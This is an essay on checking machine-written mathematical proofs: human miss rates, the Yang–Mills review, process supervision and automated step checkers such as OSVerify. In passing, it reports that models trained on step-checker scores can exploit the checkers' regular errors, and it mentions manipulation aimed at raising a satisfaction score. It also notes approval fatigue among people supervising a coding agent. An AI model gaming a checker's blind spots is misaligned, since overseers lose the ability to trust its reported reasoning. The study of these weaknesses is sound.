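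OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026 gives a first hint of what those mistakes might look like. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that the release had lost three papers to a sign error by mid-November. None of the three came with Lean code. A sign error can easily occur in a routine calculation, on which a selective referee would spend half a minute. Since the same kind of error affected all three papers, they may have shared an argument, in which case three referees working separately could all have skipped the same line.

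Three withdrawals among 722 papers is about 0.4%, far below the third of papers in which George Bergman found errors. Bergman read each paper carefully, whereas the withdrawals reflect only the errors that somebody found and acted on in about five weeks. We can't infer from them how many errors remain or whether most are in routine steps.

Readers could estimate how often a model's routine steps are flawed by checking a random sample from many of its papers. A sample from one paper is too small to be useful. If a reader checks 30 randomly chosen routine steps and finds nothing wrong, the flaw rate among such steps could still be nearly 10%. A typical human author doesn't write hundreds more papers to sample from, but if one model wrote all 722 papers, readers could check five random routine steps in each, or 3,610 in total. If they found no flaws, they could be 95% confident that the rate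 was below about one in 1,200, provided that they missed nothing and that flaws were independent. The result would apply only to that model and similar problems, but it would help referees decide whether to skip routine steps.

A model also can't take responsibility for a paper the way editors expect an author to. All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed that the author is mainly responsible for correctness. Some had met young mathematicians who were unsure of a result and hoped a referee would settle it, and these interviewees found that unacceptable. The people who have submitted machine proofs to the Erdős list while admitting they can't judge them are doing the same thing on a larger scale.

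Mathematicians can use models without giving up that responsibility. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) includes seven technical lemmas and propositions proved by two OpenAI models. The mathematicians had arrived at their main ideas by February 2026 and used the models in the last stages of the project. They generated the proofs one at a time and reviewed each carefully before adding it to the paper. This resembles step-wise approval with large steps, but in unusually good conditions. The mathematicians had designed the argument themselves, so they knew what each lemma was for and were well placed to notice if a model had proved something slightly different.

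### Rewriting a proof instead of approving it

In other cases, the model supplies the main idea too. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than n. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the company announced the result with comments from experts, who called the method "clever" and "elegant". On the same day, a group of mathematicians published a digest of the proof, which they had checked and rewritten for human readers.

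Somebody who has to restate an argument needs to know what each step uses and why it holds, and so has a chance of noticing missing steps. For example, a mathematician writing out Kempe's proof in their own notation would have had to decide which colouring the second swap starts from. Approving the model's lines doesn't require this understanding, because an approver can let a line pass when nothing looks wrong with it.

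The checking of Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem provides some evidence that experts find more errors when they try to make sense of every part of a proof than when they only follow the argument. Nick Katz attended a course of lectures in which Wiles went through the argument, and noticed nothing wrong. Later, as a referee, Katz frequently emailed Wiles questions about points that weren't clear. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed the flaw. Katz also had far more time as a referee, which may help explain why he found it then.

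Some mathematicians go further and reconstruct the proof without reading it. Geist and colleagues mention a set theorist who teaches graduate students to read the statement of a theorem, cover the proof with a sheet of paper, and try to prove the theorem themselves. A student who succeeds has strong evidence that the theorem is true, but no evidence about whether the written proof is correct.

A digest can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Its writers may repair a bad step without realizing it was bad, because they replace it with the argument they would have used. That helps readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true. But it hides the model's mistakes, so we couldn't judge from even a hundred successful digests how far to trust the model's next proof. People who rewrite proofs could help by listing everything they had to correct.

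Rewriting can also carry errors over. If the original cites a false theorem, as in Brent's example, the digest may cite it too. The writers have spent days studying the model's argument and may now share its assumptions, so they are less independent than a new reader. But they make the proof easier for that reader to check, which may be their most useful contribution.

Machine-written proofs often need rewriting. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster used Claude and Codex in their work on the equations of fluid motion. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, they thought their first draft was the worst-written piece of mathematics they had ever come across. Approving each line of a draft like that would be slow, and a tired reader is likely to accept steps they are unsure of.

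### How the Yang–Mills committee checked its proof

The most closely watched review of 2026 involved very little line-by-line approval. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that it does, and gave the material to a committee of five outside experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the related Millennium Prize problem with Edward Witten.

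Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that on 3 November they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean version with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the Lean version matched the informal proof. Two days later, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reported that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, but that the 1,147 pages of written proof would have to wait.

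By 25 November the committee had finished reviewing OpenAI's first submission. Douglas and colleagues explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first the two did not quite match, because the formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was a little too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on.

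A simpler example shows how a theorem can be too weak. Suppose someone writes a program meant to sort lists of numbers and proves that its output is always in increasing order. Every step of the proof may be right, but the same theorem would hold for a program that always returns an empty list. A stronger theorem would also require the output to contain exactly the numbers that went in. Someone who knows what sorting is could propose that requirement without reading the proof.

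The committee therefore had a computer check the steps while people judged what the theorem meant, which is almost the reverse of step-wise approval. If the five members had instead approved 1,147 pages one line at a time, they might have run out of patience before asking whether the final statement was strong enough. Even if they had finished, they would have been less reliable than the computer at checking the steps.

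Their work still depended on a few people's judgment. The committee members worked as a group and came from closely related fields, so they could all have overlooked the same necessary test. The committee withheld the proof while it worked, so nobody else could check it for several weeks, and this caused a good deal of controversy. On 9 November it announced that it was putting the proof online, though part was still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

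Douglas and colleagues defended a short delay because it lets a group like theirs release a proof with an explanation of what it does and doesn't establish. They also thought that the group applying such a policy shouldn't set it. They decided to suspend the delays until physicists could discuss the matter openly, and on 25 November they published all of OpenAI's remaining material. They marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they already knew about. This seems a sensible compromise, since outsiders can start looking for errors at once and nobody has reason to mistake publication for approval.

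### More proofs than readers

A committee like this can't look at every result. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI said about ten thousand agents had produced the proof in 88 hours. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, written later that month, notes that independent reviewers had not yet finished checking the 166-page report, including whether the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

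People have always needed a long time to check big proofs. Frederick Almgren spent over a decade writing a 1,728-page proof about minimal surfaces. Thomas Hales, whose own proof of the Kepler conjecture had exhausted its referees, wrote that he would consider himself very fortunate to work through Almgren's in a year. Such proofs used to be rare because they took years to write.

Terence Tao divides a result's progress into stages, from generating the proof to absorbing it into the field. Models have made the first stage much faster. Proof assistants can speed up part of the checking that follows, but mathematicians still have to work out what a result means, connect it to what they know, and learn to use its methods. If these later stages don't speed up too, unread proofs will accumulate.

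We can estimate the size of the queue from Greiffenhagen's figures. Refereeing 722 papers would take one person about 6,500 hours at nine hours each, or between three and four years of full-time work. At 50 hours each, it would take about 20 years. That isn't much for a profession with many thousands of members, but they can't share the work equally. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that for some papers "maybe five people in the world" can read through all the details, and those five already have their colleagues' papers to referee. The nine-hour figure also holds only if referees can safely skip the routine parts, and nobody has yet shown that they can do so for machine-written proofs.

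Even before the rise in automated submissions, editors told Greiffenhagen that there were too many papers and not enough referees. Lehalle (2026) reports in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* that several journals, including *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, have since stopped considering new manuscripts because of the number of automated submissions.

Lehalle thinks that correctness was never the main subject of refereeing. In the discussions over two of Lehalle's own papers, the main questions were whether to split one of them in two and which mathematical language to use for the other. Nobody questioned the proofs, but we would expect the same if the referees had skipped checking them, so this doesn't show that the proofs needed no checking. Lehalle also wants authors to explain why they chose a problem, which steps limit the result, and which steps others could reuse.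 These explanations would help readers absorb a paper and help referees find the hard steps.

The value of a result may also depend on the later stages. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October papers could use them in many new ways, some of practical value. This is one of his reasons for keeping human understanding at the centre of mathematics, though he grants that people could choose to leave the understanding to AI models too. A large release could also contain many theorems that nobody ever uses, so their errors may never be found.

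A journal or conference could at least ask authors to show that they understand their own papers, perhaps by requiring a video of an author explaining the work. This would be close to asking for a rewriting. An author who has only approved a model's lines may struggle to explain why the argument works or where the difficulty is, and a reviewer can notice this much faster than they could check the proof. Somebody would also have publicly vouched for the paper. But the video would be much weaker evidence that the proof is correct than that the author understands it. Kempe understood his own argument and could have explained it very well, including the step that fails. An author could also learn a convincing explanation from the model that wrote the proof, and viewers can't ask questions during a recorded talk.

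## Experiments on readers looking for errors

Measuring how often readers miss errors requires texts whose errors are already known. A few researchers have given mathematicians short arguments containing mistakes, and medical editors have sent reviewers whole papers with planted errors.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (2008), Weber asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while judging arguments about whole numbers. Weber had written one of them with a deliberate mistake. It claims to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do.

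1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes.
2. Multiply them all together, add 4, and call the result a. Dividing a by 4 leaves a remainder of 1.
3. Every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime divisor that does so too.
4. No prime on the list divides a, because each one divides the product but not the 4.
5. This contradicts line 3, so there are infinitely many such primes.

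Line 3 is false, since the only prime that divides 9 is 3. If 5 were the only prime on the list, a would be 9, and there would be no contradiction. (The theorem is true.) All eight mathematicians rejected the argument. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), gave it to another 12 mathematicians, who all rejected it, and to 18 first-year students, eight of whom accepted it.

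The two studies shared four more arguments, all attempts to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Inglis and Alcock also used one from calculus. The table shows how many people accepted each argument.

| Argument | Weber's 8 mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians | 18 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument about primes | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Two attempts with clear mistakes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 and 11 |
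| An awkwardly written proof by contradiction | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| A proof that omits a reason | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| A calculus proof | not used | 6 | 11 |

The mathematicians gave 60 correct verdicts out of 60 on the three arguments with clear mistakes. The students accepted a bad argument about half the time, so it matters a great deal who approves the steps. But even if the mathematicians' 60 verdicts were independent, they couldn't rule out a miss rate of 5%, ten times the highest acceptable rate for a single reader in the earlier example with 1,000 steps. The verdicts also covered only three arguments, none longer than about ten lines, and the readers knew they had to judge whether each was valid.

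### What experts do when they approve a step

The mathematicians rarely proved the steps they approved. Weber counted 225 occasions on which one of them read an assertion. They accepted 122 of the assertions immediately without comment, rejected 20, and couldn't decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, but worked out something close to a proof for only 15 of those. They gave an informal reason for 33, relied on examples alone for 19, and gave explanations that fitted no category for the other 10. Some may have reasoned silently about steps they seemed to accept at once, and many of those steps were easy.

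One mathematician had to judge whether 3 raised to an even power, plus 1, always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. The mathematician tried 3² + 1 = 10 and moved on. The same person, checking whether every whole number is a power of 2 times an odd number, mistakenly said that 6 is 2 cubed times 3. Both claims are true, so neither the reliance on a single example nor the mistake did any harm. Readers who test well-chosen examples will catch many false claims, but not all. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime holds for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the result is 41 × 41.

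Inglis and Alcock tracked their readers' eye movements. The mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, the mathematicians often looked back at the previous line and then returned. They did this much more often when a line needed a reason than when it only introduced a name, and this difference was three times as large for them as for the students. This suggests that experts focus on finding the unstated reason that connects one line to the next.

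Inglis and Alcock found no clear difference between the groups in how often they jumped two or more lines. Readers gain little from such jumps in a ten-line argument, so we can't tell from this result whether an expert would compare a list of cases on page 12 with the last case on page 190.

The recordings also cast some doubt on what mathematicians say about how they read. Several of Weber's participants said they first read a proof quickly for its structure, then return for the details. But the mathematicians in the eye-movement study had used half their reading time, on average, before they first looked at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof first, though her eye movements showed otherwise. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* extended the recordings to entire research papers and again found no evidence of skimming.

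The referees Greiffenhagen interviewed also said they look for the structure first, so their descriptions may be partly wrong too. However, a referee with a 70-page paper and a deadline has more reason to skip parts of it than a participant in an experiment does.

### Disagreement over sound arguments

The mathematicians agreed about the bad arguments but not about the others. The awkward proof by contradiction is correct, because if n isn't a multiple of 3, it is one or two more than a multiple of 3, and in both cases n² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Five of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians still rejected it. One complained that the author had most of the ingredients but hadn't put them in the right order.

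The proof that omits a reason goes directly from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". This step follows from the standard theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. All eight of Weber's mathematicians saw that the theorem would fill the gap. Five still rejected the proof, with some reservations, because they weren't sure the student who had supposedly written it was allowed to use it. If the student already had the theorem, the exercise would have been pointless.

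The calculus proof finds the integral of 1/x by taking the usual formula for the integral of xᵏ and letting k approach −1. One mathematician who rejected it said it didn't make clear how it was defining e and the logarithm. Another thought it was probably valid, but with "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood". The proof also assumes without comment that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which isn't always true.

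These disagreements could mean that some readers missed a problem, or that readers had different standards for what a proof may leave out. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians to judge one calculus argument and again found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. Those who had accepted it usually kept to their verdict after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Different standards are the better explanation, because someone who had missed a mistake would have had a good reason to change their mind.

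This may not be typical of ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments. More than 98% agreed about three of them, according to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), while 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a visual one. The mathematicians considered those two unusual and knew that colleagues might disagree about them. Consensus therefore seems to be strong when an argument uses standard methods and omits only what everyone expects to be omitted, and a machine-written proof may not meet either condition.

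The earlier calculations assumed that a reader never rejects a sound step. If a reader wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, the chance that 1,000 sound steps all pass is about 1 in 23,000. On average, the reader would raise about ten mistaken objections, and someone would have to separate them from the real ones.

Readers' verdicts also depend on who they think the author is. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four said they would be more inclined to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged arguments that supposedly came from either students or colleagues, and the supposed author affected how they evaluated identical text. It would be useful to know whether mathematicians read a model's proof as they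 would a student's or a colleague's, since a reader who treats the model as a trusted colleague will try to justify an odd step that they would otherwise have rejected.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Medical journals have run larger experiments. For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average. More than two-thirds of these reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

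Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported a similar experiment in the same year. They put eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* had already accepted. The 221 people who reviewed it commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking them to sign their reports, made no real difference.

Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. They randomly assigned 607 of the same journal's reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them three papers, each containing nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, which they read before any training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The training had only a small effect.

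The average miss rate in these trials was therefore around 70%, but it was higher among reviewers who approved the paper. In Baxt's trial, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. This makes sense, because a reviewer who finds few problems has little reason to object. For someone relying on an approval, the relevant miss rate is the one among reviewers who approved, which was about 83% in Baxt's trial.

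Some errors were also much easier to find than others. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected Schroter's papers noticed the biased assignment of patients to treatments, although reviewers found only about three of the nine major errors on average. Uneven difficulty makes extra readers less useful, even when readers have some chance of finding every error. Suppose that each reader has an 80% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 5% chance of finding each of six hard ones, an average of 30%. Five independent readers would together find about 48% of the errors. If each reader instead had a 30% chance of finding each error, they would together find about 83%.

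We shouldn't apply the 70% figure directly to proofs. A medical reviewer is deciding whether to recommend a paper, and may stop listing problems after finding enough to reject it. Reviewers can also reasonably disagree about whether a weakness in a trial is serious, whereas a false line in a proof is false for everyone. Baxt's most striking result seems the most relevant to proofs because it concerns a logical error. Most reviewers missed that the paper's conclusion didn't follow from its results, though they could have seen this from the paper alone.

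The mathematicians who caught every clear mistake read ten lines and had instructions to judge them, while the medical reviewers read a whole paper. Either the difference in length or the difference in instructions could explain much of the gap in performance. A person approving a long machine-written proof would have clear instructions, like the mathematicians, but much more to read than either group.

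### Long sessions and rare errors

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators missing signals. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

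The decline may be slower with proofs, because a mathematician can take breaks and reread lines, and a proof is more interesting than a pointer. It could be faster if software presents steps one at a time with an "approve" button, especially if the approver has a daily quota.

The rarity of errors is a separate problem. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people became quicker to decide that a picture contained none.

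Experts doing their own jobs show the same effect. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted X-rays with known cancers into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same X-rays in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12% of them.

If this carries over to proofs, readers will miss a larger share of a model's mistakes as the model makes fewer of them. This is an inference, since looking for a tool in a picture is very different from judging whether a lemma applies. As an illustration, we can apply the miss rates from the baggage experiment to an argument of 1,000 steps.

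| Share of steps flawed | Miss rate | Flawed steps | Flawed steps approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

The approved argument still improves as the model does, but by less. When the flaw rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the number of flaws that survive review falls only about fivefold. Someone who measured the reader's miss rate on an old model and applied it to a new one would expect 1.6 flaws to survive instead of 3.

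Airports try to counter this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and supervisors can tell who misses them. Proof checking could use planted errors in a similar way. They would have to resemble the model's real mistakes, or readers would get better at finding only the planted ones. Someone would also have to remove them all afterwards.

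### People who approve machine output every day

Programmers already review large amounts of machine-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise.

This is some evidence that reviewers can handle more machine-written work without letting through a larger share of serious errors. But companies reverse a change only if somebody notices a problem and thinks the change is worth undoing, so errors that nobody has noticed aren't counted. Programmers can also run the code, and they may discover a bug when a customer's payment fails, whereas a false lemma can go unnoticed for decades, as Noel Baker's did.

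Coding agents provide a closer parallel to approving each step, because many ask permission before they edit a file or run a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests may well be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless. To judge that, we would need to know how many of the harmful requests they approved.

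Users seem to get tired of being asked for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them had given up approving each action but still supervised the agent by watching for signs of trouble. Somebody approving a thousand steps of a proof might be tempted to do the same, although a proof gives fewer signs of trouble than a program that crashes.

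### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how often experts miss planted errors when they approve hundreds of steps of a machine-written proof. A grading session in 2026 met some of the conditions for such a measurement. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes how paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written answers to research problems. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". The graders were looking for the models' own mistakes, though, and nobody had a complete list of them, so the session couldn't provide a miss rate.

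An experimenter could start with proofs that have matching Lean versions, which would give good reason to think the original steps were sound, and then plant errors like those models make. The main obstacle is the reading time. If readers missed 30% of errors, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 planted errors. At a realistic flaw rate of 1%, those errors would be spread over 8,000 steps, which is 400 hours of expert reading at three minutes a step. Planting errors in one step out of ten would reduce this to 40 hours, but if rare errors are harder to notice, it would also make readers look better at catching errors than they are.

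## Experiments on checking model reasoning step by step

People have judged hundreds of thousands of machine-written steps, mostly to produce training data. Process supervision needs a judgement on each step, so AI developers have paid people to read solutions to school and competition problems and mark where the solutions went wrong. These projects show how well people judge steps on fairly easy material and what their judgements are useful for.

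### What the labellers did

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Labellers saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake, if any. To qualify, they had to judge at least three of four test solutions correctly. Only 21 of 91 candidates got into the pool, and the researchers later discarded the work of four who had disagreed too often with a second labeller.

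The remaining labellers agreed 92% of the time on where the first mistake was in the training data, which came from problems the model tended to get wrong. They agreed much less on whether solutions with right answers were free of mistakes, with a Cohen's kappa (the measure Geist and colleagues used for referees) of only 0.34. For one of the best models, 0.5% of these solutions counted as having a mistake if both labellers had to object, and 7.1% if one objection was enough. Labellers who see a wrong answer know to keep looking until they find the mistake. Someone approving a new proof doesn't know whether there is a mistake to find, so the lower agreement is probably the better guide to how well they would do.

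Process supervision made little difference to how often the models got the answer right. A model trained to imitate full human solutions gave a wrong final answer on 22.3% of problems, compared with 23.5% for one trained on final answers. But among solutions with correct final answers, labellers found mistakes in 11.4% of those from the first model and 19.8% of those from the second.

Six months later, process supervision looked better in a study with harder problems and far more labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to competition problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (correct but making no progress), and usually stopped at the first negative one. Before starting, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' own labels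 at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test.

The labellers knew the correct final answer, and only 14% of the solutions they labelled reached it. The researchers had chosen wrong solutions that their current model rated highly, because these were the most useful for training it. So the labellers usually knew there was a mistake to find, unlike a radiologist who rarely sees a cancer.

Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a *reward model*, which scores a solution by estimating the probability that each step is correct and multiplying the estimates, much as we did for the argument with 1,000 steps. For each of 500 test problems, the reward model picked the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams, its choice from 100 solutions per question was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8%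 for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for the most common answer.

The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again performed better, whatever the amount of data. They attribute this to step labels showing where the mistake is. If a 20-step solution has a wrong answer, outcome supervision shows only that there is a mistake, and the reward model has to learn from many other examples where it is.

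### Good training data, weak certificates

Step labels can be accurate enough to train a model but too inaccurate to certify a solution. Suppose a labeller gets 10% of labels wrong at random. A model trained on 800,000 such labels can still learn which kinds of steps tend to be bad, because the mistakes follow no pattern. But the chance that all the labels on a ten-step solution are right is only about 35%.

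The results of Lightman and colleagues show the same limit. They used a reward model to choose, from up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, the one it rated most likely to be correct at every step. The final answer was still wrong on 22% of the problems, though some of these may have had no correct solution to choose. The test graded only final answers, so nobody checked whether the steps leading to correct answers were also correct.

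Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. If the labellers all tend to miss one kind of flaw, the reward model learns to approve it, and a second model trained to get high scores may then produce that flaw more often. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly on the scores of step-checkers can exploit regular errors in those scores without reasoning any better. Lightman and colleagues didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't test for this danger. Training on approvals could raise the share of flaws that no reader can see, which was 5% in the earlier table of readers with a common blind spot.

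Developers may come to need fewer human labels. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on final-answer labels, but it agreed with human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). It had apparently learned to recognize bad steps because this was easier than working out the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar method, which rewards a checking model only for correct verdicts on whole solutions. The model's written judgements of individual steps also improve. Uesato and colleagues warned that learning to judge steps from outcomes may work better in mathematics than elsewhere, because a bad step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, whereas manipulating a customer may well improve a satisfaction score.

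### A strict check of 21 research proofs

More recent experiments use models to check research proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) tested one approach on 21 machine-written proofs from First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians posed to AI systems. Human experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 flawed.

Sun's checker is an AI agent that splits a proof into the smallest steps it can. For each step, it writes a longer derivation that reaches the same conclusion by the same route. It lists everything the derivation uses under three headings: statements from the proof itself, outside results, and routine background. It must state each outside result exactly as the step uses it, and give a proof or a precise source.

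A step passes when its derivation is complete. To fail a step, the agent must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference, then re-examine that objection in a separate stage. Steps that neither pass nor fail stay open. The agent accepts the proof if every step passes, and rejects it after a confirmed flaw or five rounds without progress.

Sun compared this agent with three simpler ways of using models from the same generation. The table gives averages over three runs.

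| Method | Flawed proofs passed, out of 10 | Valid proofs refused, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 2 | 3.67 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 1 | 2 |
| Sun's agent | 0 | 3 |

All three simpler methods passed a flawed proof about the symmetries of certain spaces. The proof used a rule about *coverings*, in which one space lies over another so that each point below has the same number of points above it. For finite shapes, a covering with two points above each point doubles the Euler characteristic, the quantity that Euler's formula computes from corners, edges and faces. The proof asserted a similar rule for infinite spaces, where it is false. Sun's agent had to state the rule as an outside result and look for support, but none existed. Daniel Biss's referees could have caught the false rule about quotient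 maps in the same way.

The agent rejected three valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. Two of them inverted diagonal entries of a matrix. The condition given in the text allows those entries to be zero, but experts in the field assume they are positive. The agent may not have been wrong to object. Five of Weber's eight mathematicians also rejected a proof because it omitted a reason that they could all supply.

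Ten flawed proofs are too few to establish a low miss rate. A checker that missed a quarter of such proofs would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. Sun's agent did better than the sentence-by-sentence method on one flawed proof and worse on one valid proof, so both got 18 of 21 right. Most of the improvement over judging whole proofs may therefore come from reading in small pieces. Sun also found that another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got all 21 right when asked to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", but suspects that its training included online discussion of the proofs.

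Human approvers could use the same procedure, whatever its exact miss rate. If they had to write out a derivation for each step and cite a source for every outside result, they couldn't approve a step merely because nothing looked wrong with it. This would be slow, which may be why Weber's mathematicians rarely worked this way.

### Filtering solutions before experts see them

OSVerify, the system that found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints, aims to filter out invalid solutions, which is a more modest goal than certifying proofs. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for problems on which models produce many attempts, few of them correct. Because rejecting a valid solution could lose a discovery, the researchers first limit the share of valid solutions the system may reject, for example to 5%. Within that limit, the system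 should reject as many invalid solutions as possible, and experts read all the solutions that remain.

OSVerify divides the work between a proposer and a validator, both language models. The proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter, and so on, always with the full text available. It can therefore find both a wrong sign in one line and a missing case that only shows when the parts are read together. The validator classifies each alleged error separately as imaginary, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify repeats this classification several times for each alleged error and rejects the solution if any of them is classified as serious often enough.

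Nie and colleagues separate finding errors from confirming them because confirming a particular error should be easier. They tested this on research problems, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The same model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific alleged errors.

They used deliberately weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that one of these models rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

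| Problems | Repeated votes on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training for the validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems (Putnam100) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Research problems (FirstProof-Eval) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

Across all tests, OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions that experts would have to read by an average of 46% compared with voting, and extra training raised this to 57%. Adding more votes eventually stopped helping. Votes from one model tend to miss the same errors, and asking the model to look for errors in a different way helped more than repeating the same question.

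This filter saves experts a lot of reading, but if valid solutions are rare, one that passes is still probably wrong. Suppose that 1% of attempts at a research problem are valid and that filtering loses 5% of those. At the rates in the table, experts would read about 68 solutions to find each valid one after voting, 45 after OSVerify, and 40 after OSVerify with extra training.

A rejection is more informative than an approval because it comes with a specific error that an expert can check. So experts could confirm the mistakes in the OpenAI preprints fairly easily once OSVerify had pointed them out, though finding them unaided might have taken a long time.

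The 5% limit is also harder to guarantee in practice. Nie and colleagues measured it on problems whose valid solutions they already knew. For new problems, someone has to set the cut-off from a sample, and it may not hold. A stricter limit can make the filter useless. When OSVerify used the weaker of their two models without extra training and was not allowed to reject any valid competition solutions, it rejected no invalid ones either.

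### The same step, written and judged

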